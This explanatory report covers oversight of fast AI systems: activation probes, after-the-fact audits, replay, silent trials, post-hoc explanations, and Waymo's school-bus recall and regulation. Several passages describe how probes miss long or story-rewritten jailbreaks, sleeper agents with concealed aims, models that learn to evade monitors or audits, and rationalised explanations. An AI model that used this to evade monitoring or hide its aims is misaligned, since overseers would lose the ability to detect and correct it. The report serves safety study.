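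Anthropic uses probes on its language models to trigger a closer check. The probes look for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues describe a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second model cleared roughly 99 of every 100 alarms. The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as an earlier one that used a language model to check everything.

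A chatbot can pause for the second check, but a fast system usually has to act before that check finishes. A car could still respond to the probe's alarm with a mild precaution, such as leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, while a slower monitor checks whether more is needed.

### When conditions change

Probes cost little to run, partly because they are simple, and they can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A standard linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in very long ones. The best probes matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the paper's findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

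The probe missed harmful requests in long prompts because it averaged its score over the whole prompt. A harmful request of a few sentences hardly changes the average when hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code surround it. Using the highest running average instead reduced the misses on long prompts to 2%. But the probe then wrongly flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, because a longer prompt has more places where the score can be high by chance. A more elaborate design missed 3% and wrongly flagged about 1%, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten as stories.

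The same tradeoff applies to a monitor on a car or robot. Averaging over a long drive may hide two seconds of danger, but reacting to every peak will produce more false alarms the longer the drive lasts.

Some robot monitors handle new tasks better than others. In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe performed almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, while Podolinsky and colleagues' score fell from 68% to 39% when a task required a skill that was missing from the training data. Detectors that look for unfamiliar activations have particular difficulty with new tasks, which can produce such activations even when the robot is doing well. Park and colleagues tested a distance measure similar to the one in VLA-FAIL, and on one robot model its balanced accuracy fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones, about the same as guessing.

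Changing the model can also break a probe. The weights in w apply to particular positions in the list of activations, and further training may change what the numbers in those positions mean. Refitting the probe is quick, but collecting new runs takes much longer. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe trains in about seven seconds, and an AI model labelled their recordings for under $50 in total.

### Predicting failure and detecting intent

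All five robot detectors predict whether the robot will fail at its assigned task, and none tests whether the model has an aim its developers did not intend. A robot that pursued such an aim competently might show no sign of failing, and its activations could look much like those of a successful run. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge a simpler version of this problem. Their monitor can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instructions, because neither the robot's activations nor its movements look unusual.

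The probes on Gemini and Claude look for harmful requests and answers, so they protect against users who misuse the model but don't detect intent of this kind either. The closest evidence comes from research on *sleeper agents*, language models that researchers deliberately trained to behave well until a certain trigger appears. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study titled "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents." The study didn't involve robots or cars, and the flaw in its models was planted. An aim that arose by accident in training might look different inside the model.

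The main obstacle to training a probe is getting labelled examples. Visible failures, such as a robot dropping a mug, are easy to recognise, though expensive to collect. To get examples of a concealed aim, developers have to plant one in a model, and they can't be sure that the probe has learned to recognise concealment rather than some side effect of the planting. Training a model against a monitor can also weaken the monitor, because the model may learn to evade detection without changing its behaviour.

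For fast systems, the evidence supports using activation monitors to warn of mistakes, mainly in robot arms. The monitors may also catch some learned shortcuts that make the robot fail. These experiments don't test whether they can detect concealed aims in such systems, though that is a plausible extension.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

An alarm prevents harm only if the system can do something safe in response. In demonstrations, Podolinsky and colleagues paused the robot arm after an alarm, moved the gripper towards the right object or place, and let the model continue. In one case, the probe raised an alarm just before the gripper missed a mushroom, and the arm picked it up after the correction. The probe also estimates what kind of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp, which could help the system choose whether to retry, stop or call for help. The demonstrations did not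 measure how often the corrections work.

A car at motorway speed would need one of the fallbacks described earlier, so each false alarm would make it brake or pull over for no reason.

A monitor can also help the robot choose between actions before it moves. Park and colleagues had a robot model propose several chunks of movement at each step and carried out the one with the lowest failure score. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. Producing more proposals takes longer, though. In the *SAFE* tests, the same robot model took about one and a half times as long to generate ten proposals as to generate one.

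## Audits after the event

An offline audit of recorded decisions has no deadline, so auditors can spend a week on a decision that took 100 milliseconds and use models far too slow to run in a car. But auditors can't undo the decision, so an audit protects people only if it leads developers and operators to make changes.

Audits take three main forms:

- *Reconstruction* works out how the system reached one decision, usually after an accident.
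- *Pattern search* looks through many decisions for something that no single one reveals. Cancelling a large order is ordinary trading, but a thousand cancellations just before profitable trades in the other direction suggest manipulation.
- *Rate estimation* counts harmful events and divides by the miles driven, hours worked or trades made.

### What a replay needs

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor would ideally run the same model on the same inputs and get the same output. The robotics system in *Retriever* (2026) is built for this. It treats messages between its parts as a log that it can add to but never edit, and the log serves as the official record. For an exact replay, the log needs more than camera images:

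| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The model needs the images, sensor readings and instructions exactly as it first received them |
| Model version | An update can change the decision |
| Random seed | Some models, including NVIDIA's driving model, start each path from random numbers |
| Timestamps | They establish which image each decision used |
| Internal state | If the model has memory, its decision also depends on earlier cycles |
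| Software, hardware and batch size | They affect how the computer rounds numbers |

*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds, based on the objects a detector has most recently found. In one run, the detector's timing varies slightly, so the planner uses the second camera image instead of the third. If that command causes a fault, the fault may not recur when engineers repeat the test with the same code and images. The proposed remedy is to make every component read its inputs and release its outputs at fixed times, even if it finishes early. On a real robot, the fixed delay would have to cover the slowest computation, so making the system repeatable would slow it down somewhat.

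It can be hard to identify which version of a cloud model a system used, because providers may change the model without renaming it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. A seed fixes the model's random choices but does not prevent differences in rounding, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026).

Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that researchers sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The server processed requests in batches, and the batch size changed the order of the additions. Keeping the order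 constant made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a speed test it raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

This problem affects a security agent that shares a server with other users, but not a car that runs its own model on one scene at a time.

### What sampling loses

Suppose a car has four cameras that each take ten images a second, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Without compression, the images take up about 900 gigabytes an hour. Few operators would store all of that for a whole fleet, so most would have to compress the images, keep only some of them, or both.

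If an operator keeps a random share of the recordings, the chance that at least one example of a mistake survives is:

1 − (1 − share kept)^(number of times the mistake happened)

If an operator keeps a random 1% of records, a mistake that happened once has a 1% chance of being in the log. It would have to happen about 300 times for the log to have a 95% chance of including at least one instance. Operators can improve these odds by also saving the moments around certain triggers, such as hard braking or an intervention by the safety envelope, as event recorders in cars do. But triggers save only the kinds of event that someone thought of beforehand, and the moments they save aren't representative of ordinary driving, so operators still need a random sample to estimate rates.

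Activations take up much less space than the images. A list of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, saved ten times a second, comes to about 150 megabytes an hour, or one six-thousandth of the space the images need. An operator could therefore keep one layer's activations for every decision and run a better probe over them a year later. The auditors would have to train that probe on the same version of the model that produced the activations.

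Auditors also have limited time. The language-model judge that took 3.75 seconds to compare a driving plan with its text would need 37.5 hours to check one hour of driving, though many copies could work in parallel.

Recording also takes computing time, so adding it only after a fault appears can change the timing that caused the fault. For this reason, *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* recommends leaving the recording code in the finished product, and reports that the extra load was acceptable.

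### Replay with altered inputs

An exact replay confirms what the model did but not why. To find out whether a pedestrian made the car slow down, auditors can remove the pedestrian from the recorded image and run the model again. Researchers use the same kind of test on reasoning text, but because this one changes the scene instead, it works on models that write nothing.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, by removing a pedestrian near the car's path from each of 246 recorded scenes. For comparison, they also darkened each image to look like night, which they thought should not affect the path. Removing the pedestrian moved the path more than darkening the image did in only 4 to 23% of scenes, depending on the model.

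The car was standing still in most of the recordings, so the researchers also told the models that it was travelling at 4 or 8 metres per second. Across all speeds, there were 787 cases in which a model planned a path within a metre of a pedestrian it could not see. Seeing the pedestrian led the model to plan a clearly different path, further away, in only 15 of those cases (1.9%).

That result is worrying but probably exaggerates the danger. The test oddly combined images from a parked car with an invented speed, and some of the models had been trained on different cameras or in simulation. Each model also planned only once per scene, while a real car replans many times a second and might brake a moment later.

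A recording doesn't change when the system makes a new decision. If the altered replay makes the car brake, the driver behind should react, but the recorded driver carries on as before. Auditors can therefore trust the first changed decision more than anything after it. A simulator can continue the scene, but someone has to specify how the other people in it would behave.

### Running a new model silently

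Developers can also compare a new model with the old one on live inputs before release. In a *silent trial*, or shadow mode, both models receive the same inputs, and developers record what the new model would do while the old one stays in control.

The best-documented example is a medical model tested in *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022). The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on test data from the original collection, but in the silent trial it fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery. Doctors never saw these predictions, so they led to no unnecessary operations.

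The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. The same sensitivity to file format could mislead an auditor who compresses a car's images for storage and then replays them, because the car's model may decide differently on the compressed copy.

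Silent trials can also reveal faults that depend on timing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which tests updates to AI systems that control robots, reports that silent trials found an average of 25 faults per series that isolated tests had missed. In eight of them, the system retried failed actions erratically.

Slow components can also run in the background. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a small network controls the car 20 times a second, while a slower system uses a vision-language model to assess the risk in each scene without influencing the controls. Developers can then check whether the car reacted to the scenes that the slower system rated as dangerous.

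A silent model receives inputs only from the situations that the old model gets into. If the silent model would have changed lanes a minute earlier, its later inputs still come from the lane the old model stayed in. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* similarly argues that once a hospital model's output triggers action, researchers have to test again whether the whole arrangement improves outcomes.

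### Explanations written afterwards

After the event, a model has time to write as much as an auditor wants about why the system acted. That model might be the system itself, if it can produce language, or a larger model that studies the recording.

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes *introspective* explanations, which draw on the internal state that produced the action, from *rationalisations*, which justify the action afterwards. The two can read exactly alike. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds two numbers using one path that approximates the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

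When a model explains an earlier decision, the explanation is a separate computation from the decision itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that the model starts from the answer it has already given and may not use the information behind the original decision. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models explained their reasoning after learning the correct answer. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model decided.

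A model's explanations of its own answers still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave one model's explanation to a second model and asked it to predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and contained some information that an outside observer would lack.

Auditors can also test an explanation by replay. If a driving model writes that it braked for a cyclist, they can remove the cyclist and check whether it still brakes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applied this idea to text by asking models for a change to the input that would reverse their decision. Larger models were better at finding a change that worked. One style of prompt made the explanations look more human but work less often, so auditors should not judge explanations by how convincing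 they sound. A failed test does not always show that the explanation was wrong. A car facing both a cyclist and a red light would brake without the cyclist, even if it had responded to both.

### What follow-up questions add

OpenAI tested asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while the original task, reasoning and answer were still in its context. A monitor could then read the reasoning the model wrote in response.

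Follow-up questions made monitoring more accurate on average across four models and the whole set of evaluations, especially when the model had originally reasoned little. Asking repeatedly helped more. The gain was smaller when the monitor was given the model's answer but not its new reasoning, which apparently contained information missing from the answer.

The method suits fast systems in one respect, because it needs extra computing only when someone decides to investigate. But OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and the models it tested were reasoning models that could reread what they had written. OpenAI suggests, but did not test, that follow-ups might also work when the original reasoning was "absent", if developers train models to expect a change in reasoning effort partway through a conversation.

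A model that acted without writing any reasoning can reread only its inputs and its action when it is later asked to explain the decision. An exact replay would restore the activations behind the decision, and the model could draw on them in its reply, but nothing guarantees that it would. In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the language model may have no information about how the action network computed the movement. A small driving network with no language can't answer questions, so any explanation has to come from another model that examines it.

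### How much a clean record proves

Auditors often have to interpret a record with no serious accidents in it. Suppose each trial has the same small probability p of causing an accident, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies the exact form to small medical trials. The approximation, called the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without an accident, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%.

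In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock apply the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. The table also gives their figures for injuries and crashes, and the time 1,000 cars would take to cover each distance if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour.

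| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 15 months |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 6.5 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 2.6 days |

These distances are minimums because they assume that nothing goes wrong. If the death rate is similar to that of human drivers, auditors would need data from about 8.8 billion miles of driving, including about 96 deaths, to estimate it to within 20%.

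The rule also assumes that the audit would have noticed an accident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns researchers not to infer safety from "zero events detected" without asking how thoroughly anyone looked. If an audit catches only a share of the events, the bound becomes:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × share caught)

Market manipulation is easier to miss than a death on the road, which people nearly always notice. If an audit finds only one in ten cases of manipulation, a trading system needs ten times as many clean trades to support the same claim as it would if the audit found every case.

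### When an audit can replace prior review

The argument for relying on audits when nobody can review an action beforehand has four steps:

1. Prior review prevents harm from the action under review.
2. An audit can't do that, but it can stop the system from repeating a mistake.
3. If each mistake does limited harm and would otherwise recur many times, stopping the repeats prevents most of the harm.
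4. So an audit can do most of the work of prior review.

This holds only if the harm before the audit is bounded, mistakes recur, and someone can correct the system. The expected harm from one flaw is roughly:

harm per mistake × (1 ÷ share caught + mistakes per day × days to correct)

The first term in the brackets is the average number of mistakes up to and including the first one the audit catches. The second is the number made after that, before the correction is in place.

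For a common, minor fault, the speed of the correction matters far more than the thoroughness of the audit. If 1,000 delivery vehicles have the same flaw and each clips a kerb once every ten days, they clip 100 kerbs a day. An audit that catches one clip in ten will find the flaw after about ten clips, and if the correction takes a week, another 700 will follow. Catching twice as many would prevent only about five clips, while correcting the flaw in a day would prevent 600.

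A safety envelope limits the harm from each mistake. Developers can also quickly add a temporary correction to it, such as a lower speed limit, while they retrain the model. They can then replay the recorded mistakes to check that the new version avoids them.

Mistakes and learned shortcuts tend to recur because a fixed model usually responds to similar scenes in similar ways. Actions that serve a concealed aim may not recur, since a model that waits for a single valuable opportunity would leave a clean record until it acts. Training on audit results could also teach the model to evade audits, as with activation monitors.

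### A rare catastrophe

Suppose a driving model has a fault that sends a car into a crowd about once in a billion miles. The fleet has a 76% chance of driving 275 million miles without this happening, so it could meet Kalra and Paddock's standard with the fault still present. The crash record would probably show no sign of the fault until a car hit a crowd.

The recordings are worth keeping because an audit could still prevent a second disaster. But in this case there is no limit on the harm that can occur before the audit. Much of a fleet can also fail at once, before anyone has examined the first case, as happened with the robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan.

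Auditors can instead look for warning signs, such as near misses, or alter recordings to create dangerous scenes that haven't happened yet. This may reveal the fault in time, if someone thinks of the right scene. For harms this severe, an audit can't replace a hard limit that applies before the car moves.

### A model updated every week

Frequent updates make correction easier, but each one weakens the evidence from earlier driving. In a week of continuous driving, the 1,000 cars in the table cover 4.2 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper bound on the death rate is 71 per 100 million miles, about 65 times the human rate. Driving 275 million miles in a week would take about 65,000 cars.

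Injuries are common enough to be slightly more informative. The fleet could show that its injury rate is below the human one if it went a week without injuring anyone. But even if it were twice as safe as human drivers, it would have a week without injuries only about one week in five.

Developers could combine the miles from several versions, but only by assuming that no update has made the car more dangerous, which is what the audit is meant to check. They can get some evidence on this by replaying last week's recordings through the new version and examining the decisions that changed. If only 0.1% of them changed, the earlier record would still be good evidence about the rest. But at ten decisions a second, 0.1% of a week's driving by 1,000 cars is about six million decisions, so the auditors could examine only a sample.

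## Oversight practice in autonomous driving

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses several of the substitutes described so far. Software on the car checks each planned path, people respond remotely to queries the car sends, and an AI model audits the recordings. By August 2026, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. In the year or so before that, some had driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

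### Checks on the car

All driving decisions happen on board, within milliseconds. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer with two halves that normally work in parallel. If one develops a fault, the other takes over. This protects against broken hardware, but presumably not against a mistake in software that both halves run.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The slow part is a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the slow part can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around. Waymo doesn't say whether this model writes text while the car is driving. The models on the car are compact versions trained by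 larger ones, so the car may not produce the explanations a larger model could write.

A separate validation layer then checks every path the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as an independent "hard backstop" that enforces physical limits and traffic laws. The layer resembles a safety envelope, but it uses AI itself, so engineers can't verify it as easily as a short formula.

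The validation layer may not be fully independent. In Waymo's 2025 design, the component that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating that path, so one error could affect both. Waymo's description of the layer doesn't include the exact limits or how often it rejects a path.

### The Critic

Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week in early 2026. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 160,000 hours of driving, which would take 4,000 people working full time to watch. Waymo instead uses a model called the Critic to search the recordings for poor driving.

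When the Critic flags an event, Waymo generates a better response to the same situation and trains the driving model on it. Waymo then tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks the correction. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that internal safety bodies, including a Safety Board, oversee the decision on whether a release is ready.

Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds its driving model, simulator and Critic from the same foundation model. If the foundation model misreads a police officer's hand signals, the Critic may misread them too.

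### Remote assistance

A Waymo car can send a question to a person when its software can't determine what to do. These remote assistants don't watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Transmitting a question and its answer therefore takes about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 6 to 10 metres. The person also needs time to look and think, so remote assistance is useful when the car can wait but too slow to prevent an imminent crash.

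In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Whether one remote assistant is enough for 43 cars depends on how often the cars ask for help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often this happens, and all of them refused to answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, also found large differences in what the companies let remote staff do. Tesla lets them drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, the car travels only 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

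The truck company Aurora doesn't allow remote driving. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora (2026) also told Markey that it records each session and links it to the employee involved, so an auditor can later check the advice as well as the driving.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In at least one case, a Waymo followed it.

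### The school-bus recall

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. These are the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

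The recorded question, a short piece of readable text, reveals more than a video would because it shows what the car was uncertain about and which answer it received before moving. It doesn't explain why the assistant was wrong or why the car acted on the answer. Markey's office wonders whether the assistant saw outdated images. That seems unlikely unless the connection was much slower than usual, because the car had already stopped for the bus before it sent the question.

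Waymo had supposedly corrected this behaviour two months earlier. The company explained the behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on to clear the road.

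To find this cause, engineers needed to know what the system had predicted, because outside video shows only a car that stops and then moves. The explanation was also specific enough to act on, and the new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

The first known case was on 22 September 2025. Waymo decided on an urgent fix 38 days later and took another 18 days to install it on all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations from that period and no collisions.

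The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, noting that most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo had installed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports totals of 19 violations recorded by Austin's schools and six by Atlanta's. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the absence of citations doesn't rule out violations that nobody noticed.

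Waymo's explanation was therefore incomplete at best. It may have been right about the cars whose software classified them as blocking the bus, but in January the car acted on a person's wrong answer. These failures can look the same from the kerb but need different corrections.

### Comparing crashes with human drivers

These violations wouldn't count against Waymo in a comparison of crashes, because none of them involved a crash. In December 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo claimed to have cut crashes with serious injuries more than tenfold compared with human drivers. Waymo didn't explain its method in the announcement.

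Waymo's researchers published the method for an earlier comparison, which covered 56.7 million miles. They estimated crash rates for human drivers from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the cities where Waymo operates, and adjusted those rates for unreported crashes. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers is reasonable, but it requires some judgement. The human rate depends on the correction for unreported crashes and on how closely the roads match those Waymo drives on. Waymo also did the analysis itself, and its total combines results from many versions of the software.

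The evidence on deaths is weaker. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 275 million miles without a death for a comparison with American drivers, and its total was still below that in August 2026. Even a record without deaths would be hard to interpret, because the American average includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo opened its freeway service only in November 2025.

The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the cars mostly drive, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of rare disasters or the safety of the latest software update.

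### Other companies

Tesla and the Chinese company Baidu run robotaxis, while Mobileye and NVIDIA mainly supply technology for other companies' vehicles. The table compares them with Waymo on four questions. "Unclear" means that the answer can't be determined from the company's public position.

| Company | Reasoning text on the road? | Limits on the planned path | What is recorded | Who can intervene |
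|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Unclear, apart from questions to remote staff | Physical limits and traffic law; exact values unpublished | Drives for the Critic to review, and exchanges with remote staff | Remote staff advise; a US team can move a stopped car |
| Tesla | Unclear | Unclear | Crash data, with descriptions withheld in 2025 | The driver in private cars; remote staff at up to 10 mph in robotaxis |
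| Mobileye | Unclear | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Unclear | Depends on the operator |
| NVIDIA | Yes in complicated scenes, with Alpamayo 2 Edge | Unclear | Depends on the carmaker | Depends on the carmaker |
| Baidu | Unclear | Unclear | Driving data before a crash, under Chinese guidelines | Remote staff, who can take over the driving |

Mobileye is the most open about limits, since its founder helped write the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formulas, which anyone can check. NVIDIA is the most open about reasoning text. Its safety programme, Halos, covers training, simulation and the computer in the car, and NVIDIA (2026) says it builds explainability into driving systems. But even if a supplier's model can write explanations, there is no guarantee that a carmaker will keep them or that anyone will read them.

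In 2025, Tesla had NHTSA withhold the descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information, so outsiders could count the crashes but learn little about how they happened. Outsiders also had no explanation for Baidu's mass stoppage in Wuhan.

### The rules and their dates

The broadest new rules come from the United Nations. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Governments have six months to object to it, so it can't take effect before late December 2026. The other text is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States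 can write into their own law.

Both depend on a *safety case*. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) defines this as a company's formal explanation, with evidence, of how it decided that its system was safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with a single pass mark that every vehicle must reach. The technical regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to keep monitoring vehicles after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

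The draft also required a recorder for "safety-relevant" performance data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. How much the recorder helps explain a decision depends on what it stores. Speed and braking data show what the car did, but investigators in the school-bus case also needed the system's predictions.

In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo notified the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later.

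NHTSA can demand much more once it opens an investigation. In the school-bus case, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to supply:

- video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it
- the paths the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users, matched to the video
- any recorded involvement of remote assistants
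- a brief explanation of the decisions that led to each collision or possible violation

Failure to answer can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation. This is the clearest demand in these rules for explanations of individual decisions, but it applies only after the event and during an investigation. The car need not have written anything at the time, so engineers can work out the explanation from the records.

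California relies more on its power to stop a service. Rules approved on 28 April 2026 let police cite the company when a driverless car breaks traffic law, as Zhou reported in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can also restrict a company's permit. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo from freeways after three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections.

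Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, not just California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo has to show the department that its corrections work before it can return to California's freeways.

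Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard based on outcomes, requiring driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also creates inspectors to find the causes of incidents, but the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

China is stricter about staffing. Trial guidelines from its transport ministry, issued in December 2023, require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Waymo's ratio of one assistant to 43 cars would fall far short of this requirement, although the Chinese operators have a more active role. The guidelines also require vehicles to save at least the last 90 seconds of data before a crash or system failure. A national standard for data recorders in new automated vehicles took effect on 1 January 2026.

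### Explanations or safe outcomes

Apart from NHTSA's demands during investigations, these rules mostly require evidence that the system as a whole is safe. This is reasonable, because the rules are meant to prevent injuries, and a company can show that its cars injure fewer people without explaining each steering decision. Explanations can also mislead, since the text a driving model writes may be false or have little effect on the path it plans. A rule that required reasoning text for every decision would favour models that write plausible text, perhaps over safer models that write none.

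The case for explanations is strongest when a dangerous act causes no harm. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so a regulator that waits for crash figures to change won't act until a child is hurt. Explanations can also separate causes that need different corrections. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, in Roads & Bridges, reports that Waymos entered construction lanes in spring 2026 partly because they were avoiding other hazards and partly because they failed to recognise the closure. Better recognition would do little to stop a car that noticed the closure but entered to avoid another hazard.

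Regulators can test a company's explanation of a violation by checking whether the violation stops, as it should if the company has found and corrected the true cause. Waymo's first account of the school-bus incidents failed this test, and its corrections for construction zones apparently did too. The test is slow, though. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the school-bus fix almost a year after Waymo installed it.

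This suggests a rule between the two approaches. Companies would have to explain every serious violation, whether or not anyone was hurt, and then report how often it recurred after they corrected it. They would also need to keep the car's predictions, planned paths and exchanges with remote staff, which takes some storage but doesn't require the car to write out its reasoning before it acts.

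## Oversight practice in robotics

Most factory robots, unlike cars, can stop at almost any moment without endangering anyone. Engineers have therefore built robot safety around sensors and switches that stop the machine whatever its software is doing. This works less well for robots that have to keep their balance.

### Three speeds

Many robots use a reasoning model to choose the next step, at most a few times a second, and an action model to compute movements tens or hundreds of times a second. Below these, a motor control layer adjusts the joints hundreds of times a second or more.

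Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot controlled by three layers of neural networks. The top layer, System 2, interprets the scene and chooses a sequence of behaviours. System 1 then sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and System 0 sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* reports that the reasoning layer in the first Helix ran 7 to 9 times a second. If System 2 runs at that rate in Helix 02, System 0 would send between 111 and 143 commands for each System 2 update.

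System 2 sends instructions to System 1 as latent vectors, which an overseer can't read. The lowest layer, System 0, is also harder to inspect than the 109,504 lines of hand-written code it replaced, which engineers could at least check piece by piece.

The top layer of Google's design is a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). It hands each step to an action model and plans the next one while the robot is still moving (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). A monitor could use that time to check the next instruction without making the robot wait. The action model can also explain its approach as it acts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics*, but these explanations need the same tests as a driving model's text.

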